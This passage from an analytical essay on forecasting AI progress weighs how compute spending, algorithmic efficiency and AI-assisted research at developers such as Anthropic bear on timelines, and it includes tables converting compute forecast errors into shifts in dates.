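This evidence is consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' projection of a slowdown starting in 2028, and simple multiplication suggests that date is about right. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and keeps tripling its spending each year, it will spend $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029. Anthropic, now spending close to $40 billion a year and quadrupling, would reach $640 billion in late 2028. Together they would then be spending more than the world's current capital spending on AI.

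Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Downing reports that Anthropic has $800 billion of contracts for chips. If it quadrupled its spending each year, it would use up that sum in 2027 and 2028, but if the contracts run for ten years, they imply far slower growth. A forecaster who knew the delivery schedule could replace OpenAI's 2025 projections with a much firmer forecast.

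### Progress without more compute

The most serious objection is that Whitfill and colleagues assume experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more chips. They acknowledge this and test one alternative that adds human researchers as a second input. In that version, with staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

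AI could add research labour much faster than hiring does. If effective labour grew tenfold each year, the same formula gives slightly faster growth in the horizon than before, even with compute growth halved. Such rapid labour growth probably would not last long, but the example shows that the 2033 date depends heavily on the assumption about labour.

According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, though he still called compute an important foundation of AI research. His statement can be reconciled with the model, which also attributes about half of all progress to algorithms. The important question is whether algorithms would keep improving if the compute for experiments stopped growing. Anthropic's record can't be used to answer it, because the company's spending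 on compute quadrupled every year.

The small size of Anthropic's training runs is harder to explain. If its runs had stayed the same size while its compute for experiments quadrupled each year, the model would predict a horizon that doubles every 14 months, compared with every 7 months when both grow. Anthropic's capabilities have improved faster than that. McCandlish expects AI to take on more algorithmic research and to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger.

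METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the result is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

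In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimates how much researchers' output would have to rise to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of that increase, or roughly four- to ninefold after rounding. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

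Compute may have played a larger role in the acceleration, and AI a smaller one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also buy them more compute. He makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If labour and compute rose in the same proportion, labour would account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

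*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's comment thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The timing fits well, since OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, and Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. METR's reasons for crediting AI with Anthropic's jump might answer this objection, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

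Even the earlier trend was less steady than the model assumes. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, and that Epoch's own capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. If the same growth in compute now produces twice as much progress, and compute growth slows to a third of its old rate, the time horizon would grow at two thirds of its old pace and much of the four-year delay would disappear.

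How much progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Automated research could keep accelerating without new hardware if r is above 1, because each improvement more than offsets the extra effort that the next one takes, but it would slow down if r is below 1. Whitfill and colleagues' λ/β is nearly the same ratio, and its value of 0.95 is too close to 1 to show which case applies.

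Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains differ too much to help. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies gains of 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and data. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains come to only 1.9x a year. The test used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model and left out reinforcement learning, so it probably misses a good deal of progress.

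Some algorithms help large runs much more than small ones, which would also explain a low figure at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that such gains make r look too high, because developers measure them while their runs are growing, and runs would stop growing if the chip supply stopped growing. He suggests comparing new and old algorithms at last year's scale, which lowers the yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold in his hypothetical example. He guesses that the real correction is also small, and has asked AI companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

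### What a forecast error costs in time

Someone who has a compute forecast and wants a date needs to know how far an error in one moves the other. If the compute forecast is wrong by a factor of k and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the date moves by

log k ÷ log g years.

| Growth in compute | 1.5x error | 2x error | 10x error | Time for compute to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
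| 4x a year | 4 months | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.6x a year | 5 months | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.4x a year | 14 months | 2.1 years | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |

The middle row uses the growth in the world's 8-bit computing capacity over the past year. The bottom row is roughly the growth developers would get from more efficient chips alone if the electrical power of their clusters stopped growing, as it did for supercomputers after 2013.

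Errors in estimates of current compute matter little while compute grows fast. Overestimating a training run tenfold, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests some outsiders may have done, shifts a forecast by less than two and a half years if compute grows 2.6x a year, but by almost seven years if growth slows to 1.4x. Errors in the growth rate matter more at either speed. A milestone that needs 100 times more compute is under five years away at 2.6x a year and almost 14 at 1.4x, so forecasters should spend more effort on predicting when growth will slow than on estimating how many chips a company has today.

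These conversions hold if algorithms advance only as fast as compute lets them, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. If algorithms improve independently by a factor of a each year, the shift shrinks to

log k ÷ (log g + log a).

If a is 6, a twofold error in compute moves the date by about three months when compute grows 2.6x a year and four months when it grows 1.4x. After a slowdown, the same error therefore moves the date by 25 months under one assumption and four under the other, and forecasts of chips or power can't show which assumption is right.

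### Why total demand is a weak input

AI timelines depend on the compute that leading developers use for R&D, which total data-centre demand follows only loosely. In 2025, US data centres used about 22% more electricity than in 2024, by Berkeley Lab's estimates, while the five leading developers' compute grew 4.2-fold.

To estimate one developer's R&D compute from the world's total AI chips, a forecaster also needs the developer's share of those chips and the share of its own compute that it uses for R&D. If the first could be anywhere from 10% to 20% in a few years and the second from a third to two thirds, the highest estimate is four times the lowest, a difference of 17 months if compute grows 2.6x a year. An error of 1.5x in the chip total, about what the range for US data centres in 2030 allows, is equivalent to five months.

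The R&D share can change quickly because serving customers takes the same chips. Suppose that a developer's total compute triples in a year.

| Inference share at the start | Inference share at the end | Growth in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | 3x |
| one third | one half | 2.25x |
| one third | two thirds | 1.5x |
| one half | one third | 4x |

In the third row, R&D compute ends the year at half what it would have been with a constant share. If growth then returns to 3x, the developer stays about eight months behind. A forecast of booming AI demand could therefore be consistent with slower AI progress for a while, particularly if demand for tokens keeps growing faster than supply, as Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI think it is now.

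Over a longer period, revenue from customers pays for research. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which implies revenue of about $17 billion, given a compute bill of nearly $10 billion. Downing reports that in the first half of the year, less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers and most of it went to R&D. If the third quarter's split was similar, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue. A developer that moved those chips to experiments would have more R&D compute this quarter but much less money for R&D compute next year.

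The line between compute for R&D and compute for customers is becoming less clear, because research agents use inference to write code and run experiments. A forecaster who counts all inference as service to customers will undercount R&D compute, and the error will grow as AI does more of the research. Developers could fix this by reporting inference for customers separately from inference for their own researchers.
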